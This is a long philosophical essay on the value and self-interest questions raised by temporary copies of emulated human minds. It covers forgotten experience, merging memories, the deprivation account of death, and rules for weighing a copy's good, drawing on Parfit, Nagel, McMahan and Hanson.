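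Whether a copy feels that it will live on may also depend on how the copies organise their work. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that appears in *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson expects that emulations who make a plan together, then split into many copies to carry it out, will feel that they are all the same person. Copies who openly disagree are more likely to see themselves as different people. He suggests that clans, the groups formed by all the copies of one human, might discourage open disagreement for this reason. If planning together can make a copy feel that it will live on, the feeling isn't much of a guide to whether it will.

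### Pain and pleasure that nobody remembers

Patients easily confuse two medical versions of the forgotten evening. General anaesthesia aims to remove the experience itself. The anaesthetist Robert Sanders, quoted in Medical Xpress (2019), describes the period as apparently "ablated" from the person's experience. Sedation can leave the patient awake and remove only the memory. According to the forum post *Some Experiments I'd Like Someone To Try With An Amnestic*, people on the right dose of a benzodiazepine, the drug family that includes midazolam, can hold things in mind and recall everything they already knew, but keep almost no new information for longer than a few minutes.

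A sedated patient is therefore in some ways like a temporary copy, with a lifetime of memories and an hour that nobody will remember. The patient may also think clearly during that hour. Eric Neyman had such an hour after wisdom tooth surgery, and in *my hour of memoryless lucidity* he concludes that nothing was wrong with his thinking except his memory. He had expected the drugs, which he lists in a later comment as midazolam, propofol, fentanyl and ketamine, to lower his IQ by about 50 points as well. A patient writing in InSight+ (2014) asked her surgeon several questions after an operation and seemed perfectly lucid to him, but she later had no memory of his visit. These are two people's reports rather than an experiment, but they make it hard to dismiss the forgotten hour as a time when the patient wasn't really conscious.

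Patients often accept an hour of experience that they will later forget. Doctors and dentists use conscious sedation for procedures such as dental work, plastic surgery and heart-rhythm corrections, and SBS reports an estimate that it would make up half of all anaesthesia in the United States within ten years. Hardly any of these patients seem to think that someone dies when they forget the procedure. That is some evidence that people don't much mind losing an hour's memories. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that patients understood what they were agreeing to, but many probably expect to be asleep.

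Whether someone remembers an hour is separate from what the hour was like. Salis and Brenna (2022), in *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics*, distinguish between analgesia, which reduces pain while it is happening, and amnesia, which stops the patient from storing a memory of it. Anaesthetists usually combine the two. Under conscious sedation, however, the patient may get amnesia with less pain relief, which is often incomplete, and so may feel pain but not remember it afterwards.

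The available figures don't measure how much pain during surgery matters while it lasts if the patient later forgets it. About one or two surgical patients in every 1,000 become aware under general anaesthesia and remember it, and by one estimate as many as 70% of them develop post-traumatic stress disorder. Both numbers leave out patients who woke, suffered and forgot. The figures do show that remembering pain can do terrible damage, which is a good reason to give a drug that blocks the memory.

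In a thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he has had his operation. The operation is very painful, patients have to be conscious for it, and a drug makes them forget it afterwards. The nurse isn't sure which patient he is. Either he suffered for ten hours yesterday or he will suffer for one hour later today. Parfit would much prefer the ten hours yesterday, and most people agree. He used the case to show that we care more about future pain than past pain. It also shows that we dread an hour of pain even when we know we will forget it.

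If ending a copy is only forgetting, you should count the copy's day fully, as you would a day of your own that you will forget. You look forward to your own enjoyment of a party even if you will forget it, and you dread your own pain in an operation even if you will forget that. In terms of the rule, the comparison with forgetting lowers L towards zero but raises w towards 1.

Somebody who takes this view has to count a copy's miserable working day as bad for themselves. They can't comfort the copy by saying "you're only going to forget this" and also ignore how the work feels because somebody else is doing it. Likewise, if plumbing is unpleasant and the copies' hours are the forgotten hours of Hanson's plumber, then the plumber remembers a life of leisure but mostly lived a life of unpleasant work.

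### When the memories come back

If the copy's memories return to the original, nobody has to forget anything. Parfit's thought experiment My Physics Exam best supports the view that nothing is then lost. In it, a candidate divides his mind to try two methods at once.

The division has some basis in fact. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the fibres that join the two upper halves of the brain, and the operation can leave a patient with two streams of consciousness. Parfit describes a simplified version of the tests that showed this. The patient looks at a wide screen that is red on the left and blue on the right, and reads the question "Which is the only colour you can see?" One hand writes "Red" and the other writes "Blue", because each half of the brain sees one colour and is unaware that the other sees a different one.

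The exam candidate has a device that lets him do this by raising an eyebrow and undo it by lowering the eyebrow. In one stream, he remembers deciding to use his right hand for the longer calculation, and he starts work on it. He can see his left hand working on the other calculation, but he has no sense of doing that work. He has to look to find out how it is going, as he would with a neighbour's work at the next desk.

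When both calculations are done, the candidate is about to lower his eyebrow and reunite the two streams. Parfit says that in each stream he should expect to suddenly seem to remember working at both calculations, each without being aware of the other. Neither stream has anything to dread here. If we counted three people, we would have to say that the candidate is wrong to remember both calculations as his own. Parfit adds that after several divisions and reunions, neither stream would still suspect that the other was somebody else. A mental history could be like a river, which sometimes divides into separate streams, rather than a canal with one channel.

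Parfit finds it plausible to count only one person in the exam because the candidate soon reunites his mind and has only one body. A copy on a separate machine is also reunited soon, but there are two bodies. I doubt that this matters much for emulations, who may change bodies as easily as clothes. If you woke up every morning remembering both yesterday at your desk and yesterday in a meeting across town, it would be natural to say that you had done both, and L would be zero.

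David Brin's novel *Kiln People* (2002) describes a society in which people imprint their memories on clay duplicates that last about a day. A duplicate that gets home in time can have its memories loaded into the original. Most duplicates want this, because their experience will then be continuous with the original's. The book opens with a private detective's duplicate fleeing pursuers across a city. It reaches safety, and the detective receives what it has learned. Another duplicate, created to do chores, goes to the beach instead, decides that it is an imperfect copy, and declares its independence.

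In the novel the original chooses whether to load the memories, and there are good reasons to refuse, since a day of housework is probably tedious to remember. But the original can refuse after the duplicate has lived its day. That decision determines whether the day was part of a continuing life or a forgotten stretch, and by then the duplicate can't influence it. If forgetting is a small loss, the refusal does the duplicate little harm. The duplicate might reasonably disagree, since it may have worked all day believing it would remember the work.

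Nobody knows how to combine the changes in two emulated brains that have both been awake all day, which is what loading a copy's memories would require. Brin's clay copies make this look easy.

The simplest way to merge the two emulated brains is to take each connection's strength at the moment of copying and add the changes that have since occurred in both brains. Suppose a connection had a strength of 10 at copying, and by evening it is 12 in the copy and 11 in the original. The merged brain gets 10 + 2 + 1 = 13. This might work if the two days had altered different connections, but brains store many memories in overlapping sets of connections, so a change that records the copy's meeting may disturb something the original learned at lunch.

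The scheme also goes wrong when the copy and the original learn the same thing. If both hear the same bad news, and it raises the connection from 10 to 12 in each of them, the scheme adds both increases. The merged brain ends up with 14 and is more upset than either was. Programmers face a similar problem when two people edit the same file. Their software combines the edits that don't conflict and leaves the rest for a person to settle. If the copy has decided to resign from a job and the original has decided to stay, it isn't clear who should settle the conflict.

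Even if memories transfer perfectly, the two lives have to stay in some proportion. At the end of *Kiln People*, the independent duplicate's memories go into the detective's body and effectively replace his own, so the body goes on with the duplicate's personality. If a copy has been away for an afternoon, we can say that the original gains an afternoon when they merge. But if the copy has been away for thirty years and the original has slept through most of them, the person who wakes up will remember far more of the copy's life than of the original's.

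### When only some of them come back

An operator might bring back only some of the copy's memories, such as those of its work but not its dinner, or its factual knowledge but not its moods. The original would then recover some of the learning that is lost when an ordinary spur ends. Whatever the copy cared about and couldn't pass on would still be lost, and we can't measure that loss by the share of memories that came back.

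Returning only some of the copy's memories to the original can be worse than returning none. Suppose the copy quarrels with a colleague at two o'clock and makes up with them at five. If only the memory of the quarrel returns, the original will resent someone who has already apologised. Or suppose the copy decides to drop a chapter from the report. If the decision returns without the reasons for it, the original will feel sure that the chapter has to go but be unable to say why. It would be better for the copy to spend its last ten minutes writing the original a letter about what it decided and why. This may preserve more of what mattered to the copy than a random half of its memories would.

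A letter is a good way to pass on decisions and discoveries, because the reader can adopt them the next day, but it is a poor way to pass on attachments. If the copy falls in love with someone over dinner, it can tell the original in a letter, but that person will still be a stranger to the original.

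## How bad is the ending for someone who has existed for a day?

A copy that falls in love over dinner can lose something its original never had. Suppose the copy is a person with its own interests, and that deleting it ends its existence rather than just making someone forget an evening. In the running example, the copy has a day worth 0.6 of a good day before an operator deletes it in its sleep at nine in the evening. The original has 14,600 good days left. The copy has the same mind and could presumably have enjoyed about as many if the operator had left it running.

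### What deletion takes away

Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970) argues that if death is bad, it is bad because life is good and death removes the rest of it. Philosophers call this the deprivation account. Nagel argued that nobody objects to death because of what being dead is like. Most of us don't mind being unconscious, and people who like the idea of being frozen for three hundred years do so because they expect to wake up and carry on with their lives. He also argued that the harm of death doesn't grow with time spent dead, as the good of life grows with time spent living. Bach had more of that good than Schubert because he lived longer, but Shakespeare hasn't suffered more harm than Proust by being dead longer.

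The American philosopher Fred Feldman turned the idea into a formula. An event's value for someone is the value of the life they lead if it happens minus the value of the life they would lead if it didn't. The copy's whole life is worth 0.6 if the operator deletes it and 0.6 + 14,600 = 14,600.6 if the operator leaves it running. So the deletion's value for the copy is 0.6 − 14,600.6 = −14,600.

Being asleep and never finding out doesn't make the ending any less bad for the copy. Nagel imagines a brain injury that reduces an intelligent adult to the condition of a contented infant. The patient doesn't mind, but we still think something terrible has happened to the adult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Nagel's view that every death is an evil with the view of Bernard Williams, who was more concerned with premature death. If we go by the age of its mind, the copy's death is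 premature on any view.

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus would have said that the copy loses nothing. Burton (2009), in *Stoic Reflections on Thomas Nagel's Account of Death*, quotes his reason: "when there is death we do not exist." On this view, deletion cannot be bad for the copy while the copy is running, because the deletion has not happened yet, or afterward, because the copy no longer exists.

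Jeff McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), replies that this depends on the doubtful assumption that a misfortune can happen only to someone who exists when it occurs. He describes a man on a remote island whose life's work collapses back home. A shark kills the man before the news arrives. It's hard to believe that the collapse is a terrible misfortune for him if it happens an hour before he dies but no misfortune at all if it happens an hour after.

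McMahan also shows that accepting Epicurus's argument would change less than it seems. Even if deletion isn't bad for the copy, living on could be good for it, so the operator would still have a reason to leave it running at nine o'clock.

The deprivation account leaves open when the copy suffers its loss, though the answer doesn't change how large the loss is. Ben Bradley (2009), in *Well-being and death*, argues that death is bad for its victim afterwards, at the times when the victim would have been living well. On this view, the copy's death would be bad for it on each of the next 14,600 days. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, most theorists reject this because they think nothing can be harmed while it doesn't exist. Nagel thought the loss doesn't have to occur at any particular time.

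### Is a day-old copy like a day-old baby?

On the simplest version of the deprivation account, the worst time to die is just after you begin to exist, because you have the most to lose then. McMahan finds this hard to believe. According to a reviewer in the Times Literary Supplement, McMahan holds instead that dying one day after birth is substantially less bad than dying at thirty-five, although the baby loses about twice as many years. The copy is also one day old, so perhaps its ending is a small loss too.

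But McMahan's reason for discounting the baby's loss doesn't apply to the copy. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan explains that the strength of your interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how strongly you are linked to the person who will receive it, mostly by the psychological connections Parfit described. He calls this a time-relative interest because it can change over time. A newborn has almost none of these links to the adult it may become, so the life it loses is rather like somebody else's. The copy has decades of memories and, if it kept running, would wake tomorrow with nearly all of them.

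Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose a baby has 29,200 good days ahead, and its links to its later self have an average strength of 0.01. Its interest in living is worth 0.01 × 29,200 = 292 good days. Suppose the copy has forty years, or 14,600 good days, ahead, and its links to its later self weaken steadily from 1 tomorrow to 0.5 at the end, an average of 0.75. Its interest is worth 0.75 × 14,600 = 10,950 good days. McMahan's account therefore reduces the copy's loss by only a quarter, which makes little difference here.

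McMahan counts a psychological link only if the same working brain tissue carries it, so he would have no self-interested reason to care about a perfect replica of himself. The same would apply to an original and its emulated copy, but the copy could still have a self-interested reason to care about its own future if the same hardware would have kept running it.

The copy remembers thousands of ordinary mornings and has every reason to want another. One could also object that a life of forty years was never a real possibility for a spur, which normally lasts a day. Nagel asks a similar question about the human lifespan, and points out that blindness is no misfortune for a mole. But he answers that a mole can't appreciate sight, whereas life has already made us familiar with what death takes away. The copy's memories make it familiar with life in the same way.

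### Two baselines

At nine in the evening, the operator has to choose between deleting the copy and leaving it running. The original had a different choice that morning, which was whether to run a copy for a day.

| What happens | Good days |
|---|---|
| The original never runs the copy | 0 |
| The original runs it for a day and ends it | 0.6 |
| The original leaves it running | 14,600.6 |

The copy loses 14,600 good days compared with living on, but gains 0.6 good days compared with never running. So the deletion looks terrible in the evening, but the lost future gives the original no reason against starting the copy in the morning, because a copy that never runs doesn't get those 14,600 days either.

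The original should not subtract 14,600 for the deletion without also counting the copy's creation, since the plan for the day includes both. If we count the deletion as taking away a future worth 14,600, we have to count the creation as first providing a life worth 14,600.6, and the difference is again 0.6.

McMahan describes two old men, Faust and his friend Fred. Faust drinks an elixir that makes him eighteen again, but Fred gets none. A bus kills them both on the first day of Faust's second youth. McMahan thinks that Faust's death is more tragic, since he had so much more ahead of him, but that Faust isn't the more unfortunate man overall, because Fred never had a second youth to lose. Similarly, an ending can be dreadful for a copy without leaving the copy worse off for having had the day.

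McMahan makes the same point, that "it can be better for a person to suffer a worse death," about a newborn who will die at one month without treatment and at thirty-five with it. He thinks death at thirty-five is worse for the person who dies, but we should obviously treat the baby.

McMahan would say that a life worth living is good for the person who has it, though he wouldn't say that running the copy makes it better off, because if it weren't run, there would be no copy to be worse off. Nearly everyone agrees that a life of pure misery is bad for the person who has it, so it would be odd to deny that a pleasant life is good for the person who has it. The 0.6 can therefore stay in the sum.

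The table also includes the option of leaving the copy running, which the original may not have considered. At the earlier price of 0.5 a day for hardware, an agent who gives the copy full weight gains 0.5 from each further day worth 1 to the copy. That agent has a strong reason to keep paying if they can afford it. If they can't, they must again choose between 0.6 for the copy and nothing. In either case, the value of the longer life doesn't count against making a copy.

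### Who would have been spared?

Parfit called a closely related puzzle the Non-Identity Problem. In McMahan's example, a doctor advises a woman to wait several months before conceiving and take folic acid in the meantime. She ignores the advice and has a child with spina bifida. If she had waited, she would have had a different child. As long as the actual child's life is worth living, they can't complain that waiting would have been better for them.

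The copy can object at nine o'clock that the operator should leave it running. But if it objects that the original should never have made a one-day copy that morning, it is asking for an outcome in which it would never have existed.

McMahan has a case that fits the copy even more closely. Ivan shoots and kills a cavalry officer, but if Ivan had missed, Boris would have shot the officer a few seconds later. We don't want to say that the officer lost only a few seconds of life. So when we ask what would have happened if someone hadn't died, McMahan suggests imagining away the whole chain of causes that led to the death. In this case that includes the war, and without it the officer would probably have lived for many years.

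The causes of the copy's deletion include the original's plan to have a worker for one day. Without that plan, the copy would not have been deleted, but it would not have existed either. McMahan's own example is Genette, a young woman who dies of an incurable genetic condition without which she would have been somebody else. He considers three responses. Perhaps her death is no misfortune, because she had the longest life she could have had. Perhaps we should compare her with someone very like her who lacks the condition. Or perhaps we should imagine that she has the condition but its effects never appear, even though this is physically impossible.

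It is easy to imagine the fatal effect never appearing in the copy, because the operator can just leave the machine on. This makes the deletion a clearer misfortune than Genette's death. But it compares deleting the copy with leaving it running, which is the choice faced in the evening. McMahan says that a practical decision should depend on what the people making it can still change. In the morning, the original can still decide whether to make a copy at all.

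This reasoning fails if the person who wakes as the copy existed before the copying and would otherwise have lived longer. That could be true under David Lewis's way of counting people, or if the agent's soul might go to the emulation. Someone who believes this can subtract the value of the whole lost future at the start.

The question arises without any unusual theory of identity when an emulation comes from an archive. Suppose an employer has the only file of a paused emulation, wakes it for a day's work and then deletes everything. If the employer had left the file alone, someone might have restarted the emulation later and let it live. A 1% chance of 14,600 good days is worth 146 good days, far more than the 0.6 the emulation gets from its day. The employer can avoid this loss by waking a duplicate and keeping the archived file. But if nobody would ever have restarted the file, the emulation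 loses nothing compared with staying in the archive.

### What the copy wants

Any dread a copy feels during the day already counts in the value of that day, but a copy that doesn't dread the end can still want to keep living. *My attitude towards death* (2022) describes fear of death and love of life as quite separate reasons, in its author's experience, for wanting to avoid death. A copy that loves life and isn't afraid may hope all day to wake up tomorrow and still fall asleep calmly at nine o'clock.

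If the original never runs the copy, there is neither a lost future to regret nor a disappointed hope. Starting the copy creates that hope, and ending the copy leaves it unfulfilled. The unfulfilled hope could therefore count against starting the copy in the morning, even though the deprivation account gives no reason against it then.

Many of the copy's wishes are still fulfilled after it ends, because the original shares them and can act on them. If the copy wants its children to grow up safe and happy and the report to reach the client on Friday, the original will look after the children and send the report. Nagel thought that breaking a promise to a dying man injures him even after his death, so the copy may benefit from promises the original keeps after the copy has ended.

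The original can't fulfil the copy's wish to wake tomorrow or to watch its daughter graduate, though the original, who has the same memories, will be at the graduation. Other wishes are harder to classify. "I want to finish my novel" was unambiguous when only one person could finish it, but the copy now has to work out whether it wants the novel to be finished or wants to finish it itself. The original can fulfil only the first of these wishes, and the copy can help by leaving notes.

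McMahan thinks that a death is worse when it makes earlier efforts pointless, especially if the person made sacrifices for a future that never comes. If a copy remembers ten years of piano practice, that practice isn't wasted when the copy ends, because the original can still give the concerts, though the copy may be sorry that it won't be the one on stage. The ending wastes only the efforts that the copy began that day and can't hand over.

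It is unclear whether a wish that nobody has yet can count against creating the person who would have it. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan calls an interest dependent if it will exist only because of the act we are considering. The copy's interest in waking tomorrow is dependent in the morning, when the operator is deciding whether to run the copy, but by the evening that interest exists whatever the operator does.

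McMahan argues that dependent interests sometimes count. In his case Suffering Later, doctors can save a fetus, but it will then have a few weeks of mild pleasure, some years that are neither good nor bad, and finally months of intense suffering before it dies. He thinks they shouldn't save it, although the fetus now has at most a negligible interest in avoiding suffering so far off. But he also considers an asymmetry between suffering and benefits. A future interest in avoiding suffering gives us a reason not to create that interest if it would go unsatisfied, while a future interest in having a benefit gives us little or no reason to bring it about. Waking tomorrow is a benefit, and a copy that ends in its sleep doesn't suffer. So McMahan's argument against creating misery doesn't show that we should count the copy's unfulfilled hope of waking as a harm.

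An unfulfilled wish may be bad in itself, even if it never hurts, but it can count only a little. Most people die wanting something more from life, so if such wishes counted heavily, it would be wrong to have children. Even a small harm may still matter a lot to a temporary copy. A harm big enough to cancel out one good day is trivial in a life of seventy years, but it outweighs the copy's whole life if that life is a single day worth 0.6 of a good one.

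The philosopher Frances Kamm gives another reason to count the copy's ending as slightly bad. Belshaw explains in *Almost Over*, a review of her book, that losing years by dying early seems worse than missing the same number by being born late. Kamm argues that this is because death happens to a person, takes away a life they already had, and ends all hope of a good future. She calls these features insult factors. They are absent if nobody starts the copy, so they could count against starting it even though the lost years don't.

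Neither argument gives a value for L. One way to find one is to ask how good a copy's day would have to be for you to think the copy worth running for its own sake, knowing that it would hope for another day and not get one. If an ordinary good day would be just enough, L is 1, and the copy in the example has a life worth 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, slightly worse than nothing. For someone who would require a wonderful day, worth three ordinary ones, L is 3.

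A different kind of objection would be that it is wrong to create people in order to end them. A couple might want a child only on condition that they may painlessly end its life at ten. Ten happy years are better than nothing by the calculation above, but hardly anyone would let the couple go ahead. The obvious explanation is that parents may not treat a child like that, whatever the child gains from living. McMahan similarly says that killing a man who has one day left, and will spend it in bed, is seriously wrong because it fails to respect him, although he loses very little.

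People disagree about whether such a rule covers emulations. In 2016, a reader of the economics site Econlib imagined turning on an emulated chef, asking for a recipe and turning the chef off. The reader guessed that Hanson would call this murder but most people wouldn't. If it is murder, that is a moral reason not to do it, separate from the penalty.

### Short lives that people want to keep

Hanson has long expected emulations to want to live. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he predicted that evolution would favour uploads who value life "even when life is hard or short". He thought a world full of them could be good. The researcher Stuart Armstrong disagreed in an online discussion because he didn't want a future with so much death and so little individual choice.

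Hanson replied that emulations would add trillions of lives worth living to the billions of human lives that would exist anyway. He said that any competitive future contains a lot of death if we define death broadly. But he thought people needn't feel terror at it, because terror depends on how they think about what is happening. He also suggested that Armstrong must believe most humans in history had lives not worth living. Armstrong answered that he would have preferred those lives to be better rather than more numerous. He would even accept a future without himself or any copy of himself to avoid the one Hanson described.

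They were arguing about what sort of future to want, but their disagreement also bears on L. Hanson can treat an upload's wish to live as a sign that its short life is good, while Armstrong's side can treat it as a wish that the ending frustrates, so a stronger wish seems to support both. The wish is weak evidence for Hanson, because evolution could make uploads cling to life whether or not they enjoyed it. But if the day is enjoyable, Armstrong needs a further reason to think that the frustration outweighs the enjoyment.

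Another participant in the discussion, a middle-aged translator, had no wish to die and was looking forward to a holiday. But if someone had proposed creating another person to live the same life, the translator would have asked why on earth they wanted to. Someone can consistently want their own life to continue and see no reason to start another like it.

### Three possible charges

An original deciding in the morning could reasonably set L at zero, the value of about one good day, or the value of the whole lost future. Zero is right if the original cares only about what the ending takes away and compares the copy's day with no copy at all. Epicurus would also set L at zero. About a day is a reasonable guess if the original thinks that the copy's unfulfilled wish to wake tomorrow, or the insult of losing a life it already had, is bad in itself.

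The choice between these two doesn't change the decision in the example, since running the copy is better either way. It would matter for a small errand worth 0.2 to the original. If the ending counts as no loss, the total is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If it counts as a loss of one day, the total is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and an agent who gives the copy full weight should do the errand themselves.

To count the loss as 14,600 days, the agent has to make a much stronger assumption, which is that copying takes those days from somebody who would otherwise have had them. That could happen on Lewis's way of counting, or if a soul might end up in the wrong place. If the agent gets 14,600 only by imagining the copy left running, the figure is a reason not to delete the copy in the evening, and it should count in that decision rather than in the decision to make the copy.

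## Should a self-interested agent count the copy's good as its own?

However bad the ending is for the copy, it lowers an agent's utility only if the agent gives some weight to the copy's good. A self-interested agent gives weight only to its own good, and it's clear enough what that means when the agent has one future. On the evening before the copying, the agent has two futures. One person will wake at home with forty years ahead, and another will wake in a hotel room with a day. Dufner (2011) points out in *Subjective Prudential Value* that what self-interest recommends depends on what we take the self to be. Someone about to be copied has to settle that question, which most people never need to do.

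### Three rules for two futures

The agent could count only what happens to the original, or it could add together what happens to both people. It could also treat the copying like the toss of a fair coin, as if it had one chance in two of waking as the original and one in two of waking as the copy. In the running example, the original has 14,600 good days left and gains 2.5 from the copy's work, while the copy's day is worth 0.6. Before any charge for the ending, the rules give these totals in good days:

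| Rule | No copying | Copying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the original | 14,600 | 14,602.5 | +2.5 |
| Add both lives | 14,600 | 14,603.1 | +3.1 |
| Even chance of being either | 14,600 | about 7,301.6 | about −7,298 |

The even-chance figure is the average of the two lives, (14,602.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 7,301.55. An agent who follows this rule sees a loss of about twenty years, while one who follows either of the other rules sees a small gain.

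### Counting only the original

Common sense suggests counting only the original's good. Dufner quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought the distinction between one individual and another was "real and fundamental", so that each of us cares about our own existence in a way we don't care about anyone else's. The original and the copy soon become two individuals, and the original will never experience what the copy enjoys.

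Labukt (2025), in *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*, uses a thought experiment to test the idea that a copy's good counts as your own. A truthful demon tells you that tomorrow it will scan you harmlessly and build a replica of you on Mars. Either the original or the replica will then be as happy as possible, and the other as unhappy as possible. You choose which, and then forget the conversation. If you cared equally about both, you could let the demon toss a coin. Labukt finds such indifference very hard to believe, and most people would surely choose the happy life for the original.

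This suggests a weight below 1, though not necessarily zero. In another offer, the demon will torture either the replica for a month, or the original for one week and a stranger for the rest of the month. Taking the month as four weeks, an agent who gives the replica weight w counts the first option as 4w weeks of torture and the second as one week, because the stranger doesn't count. So the agent should accept the week if w is above a quarter. We could measure w by varying the length of the original's share. Labukt doubts there is a reason to accept any torture to spare the replica, which would mean w = 0, but allows that somebody might reduce their concern by only two thirds. For that person w is a third, so they would accept up to about nine days.

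Robert Nozick tried to explain why we favour the original without dismissing replicas altogether. He thought you should care mainly about your "closest continuer". While the original is alive, a replica gets only some of your concern, but if the original is destroyed, the replica gets all of it. You would therefore give a temporary copy's good little weight for as long as it runs, because its original outlives it.

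Labukt objects with a case in which the scan fatally injures the original, who will die in about a week. A demon plans to torture the replica for one day, two weeks from now, but will do it in two days instead if you accept a couple of hours of torture now. On Nozick's view, you have a good selfish reason to accept, because the replica will be your closest continuer in two weeks, when you are dead, but not in two days, when you are still alive. Yet accepting seems absurd, since the date makes no difference to the replica.

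The original-only rule also needs a way to identify the original. Suppose an operator duplicates the file of an agent that is already an emulation, starts both copies, and later tosses a coin to decide which to delete. Before the toss, nothing makes either one the original. The agent could decide to call the survivor the original, but then it would be choosing which life to count as its own by which one goes better.

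In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates where this leads by imagining that he defines only lottery winners as Eliezer Yudkowskys and plans only for futures in which he wins. The next day he wakes up and finds that he has lost anyway.

### Adding both lives

An agent who accepts Parfit's view of what matters in survival has a good reason to add the copy's good to its own, since its psychological connection to one successor is no weaker when the other also exists. It can then count the copy's pleasant day as an extra benefit to itself.

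But an agent can add up any number of these bonuses. Since 14,600 / 0.6 is a little over 24,333, the agent should be willing to give up its whole future for 24,334 copies that each do one day's work and end. Few egoists would consider that self-interested. If the agent also subtracted a loss of L = 0.6 for each copy's ending, it would refuse the trade, because each copy's day would then be worth nothing to it.

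The discussion of Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* includes a rule that prevents the exchange without imposing a charge. The best-off successor gets a weight of 1, the second-best r, the third r², and so on, with r between 0 and 1, so the weights never add up to more than 1/(1 − r). If r is a half, the copy in the running example adds 0.3 and the total gain is 2.8, while the 24,334 copies are together worth less than 1.2. The drawback is that the last of a thousand identical spurs counts for practically nothing, even though its day is as good as the first one's.

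Anyone who adds the two lives together should also start adding only from the moment of copying. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* shows why, although it is about morality, not self-interest. Six people are sharing a cherry pie, and one of them will divide into a hundred people next week. On David Lewis's way of counting, those hundred people already share one body and enjoy the same pie. One slice gives 32 units of enjoyment, and the whole pie gives 63. If the other five give up their slices, they lose 160 units in total, while each of the hundred gains 31, for a total of 3,100. Adding up the enjoyment therefore implies that the five should go without. A forty-year-old egoist who added whole lives this way could count those forty years twice by running a copy for one second.

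### The even chance

Yudkowsky states the intuition behind the even-chance rule in *The Anthropic Trilemma*. In his example, someone stops a conscious computer program, copies it and starts both. If one will see red and the other green, it seems the program should anticipate each colour with 50% probability.

*Sider's stage theory and expectancy prior to personal fission* turns this intuition into an argument about betting. A man called Stagio is about to divide into two people. One will wake in a green room and the other in a blue room, both with the lights off, and each will have as much money in the bank as Stagio had. A bet costs one dollar and pays three dollars in the green room and nothing in the blue room. In the dark, each man should think he has an even chance of being in the green room, so each should want the bet. If Stagio has to pay the dollar before he divides, he knows that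 both men will regret it if he doesn't. He should therefore bet as he would on a fair coin. The argument extends to the case where the lights are on, since both men would have wanted the bet in the dark.

This is a good argument for giving equal weight to two people who are both going to exist, but it doesn't support the loss of 7,298 days. Stagio's successors end up with a gain of two dollars and a loss of one, so he should take the bet whether he adds the results (+1) or averages them (+0.5). Adding and averaging always lead to the same choice when the number of successors is fixed. They differ on whether to have another successor, and Stagio's bet doesn't involve that decision.

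Averaging gives strange answers for short-lived copies. The agent loses almost as much if the copy runs for one second as if it runs for a day, but it loses nothing if the machine fails just before the copy starts. If the agent runs a thousand spurs for a day, its average falls to about 15 good days, which is almost as bad as dying, even though the original lives for another forty years.

*Fission, Self‑Interest and Commonsense Ethics* (Noonan 2023) describes a case, devised by the philosopher Jacob Ross, in which acting on an expectation of this kind leads to a terrible choice. Clive can have one successor, who will suffer ten years of torture, or two successors, one of whom will suffer ten years and the other nine. A coin toss decides which of the two gets the shorter term, so Clive can expect 9.5 years whichever of them he turns out to be. Self-interest therefore seems to favour having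 two successors, even though this only adds a second victim.

Noonan, defending Lewis's way of counting, replies that nobody expects 9.5 years. If Clive is going to divide, neither of the two people who share his body can yet think of himself apart from the other, so 9.5 can't be the right figure for any single chooser. If Noonan is right, nobody expects the average of 7,301.6 days either.

On the evening before the copying, the agent has nothing to be uncertain about, unless it has a soul that could go either way. Uncertainty comes later, when a copy wakes in the dark and doesn't know which of the two it is. *Sider's stage theory* accepts this. In its example, Stagio can be sure before the division that he will win a bet and also sure that he will lose it, so he has a new kind of expectation that only guides his bets as a probability would. In the comments on *When is a mind me*, one reader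 asks what it means to say that somebody "should anticipate" something, and whether it is only a way to increase a term in a utility function.

Anticipation may still matter to self-interest. Weber notes that you seem to have a self-interested reason to care about a future person whose experiences you can anticipate having. But if you can anticipate both the original's and the copy's experiences, you have a reason to care about both, not a reason to care only half as much about the original.

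Compared with not copying, the average under the even-chance rule is ½ × 2.5 + ½ × (0.6 − 14,600), where 0.6 is the value of the copy's day and 14,600 is a deduction for the forty years the copy doesn't get. The large loss comes from that deduction, which is the largest possible one for the copy's ending. The even-chance rule therefore has the same weakness as the deduction, because it treats the missing forty years as taken from somebody who would otherwise have had them.

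### When the two copies disagree

After the copying, an agent may also change how much weight it gives the copy's good. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, describes three ways selfishness could work inside an agent.

One kind of selfish agent values only its own perceptions. When someone copies it, each copy wants good experiences for itself.

Another kind of agent has a fixed utility function that describes the agent in detail. If the description fits anyone with the agent's memories, the original and the emulation will each care about both of them. If it fits only one particular living body, the emulation will care about the original but not about itself.

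The third kind starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. If this agent goes to bed before the copying, w is 1. In the morning, one successor sees a hotel room and the other a familiar bedroom, and w is 0 from then on.

Wei Dai thinks that humans can't have started with the fixed description, because nobody is born with a detailed account of themselves in their brain. The other two designs have a flaw when an agent is about to be copied. Suppose one of the copies will have to choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent wants that copy to choose the 2 units, since both copies are its future selves. But when the time comes, the copy takes the 1 unit for itself. An agent who foresees this would want to change its values before being copied.

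The original and the copy may both back out of an arrangement that would benefit them both. Suppose the agent plans for the copy to spend its last free hour writing a careful note, which would leave the copy 0.1 worse off but the original 0.2 better off the next day. In return, the original will pay for a better dinner for the copy, which would leave the original 0.1 worse off but the copy 0.2 better off. If the agent gives the copy's good the same weight as its own, both favours are worth doing. By evening, though, the copy would rather rest and the original would rather keep the money. If neither does its part, each ends up 0.1 worse off than if both had.

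A rule in *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* would settle half of this disagreement. Under this rule, a copy counts its own good while it exists, and after that it counts the average good of the copies that remain. The note helps the original on a day when the copy will be gone, so the copy counts the whole 0.2 and writes the note. The rule gives the original no such reason to buy the dinner, because the original goes on existing and counts only its own good.

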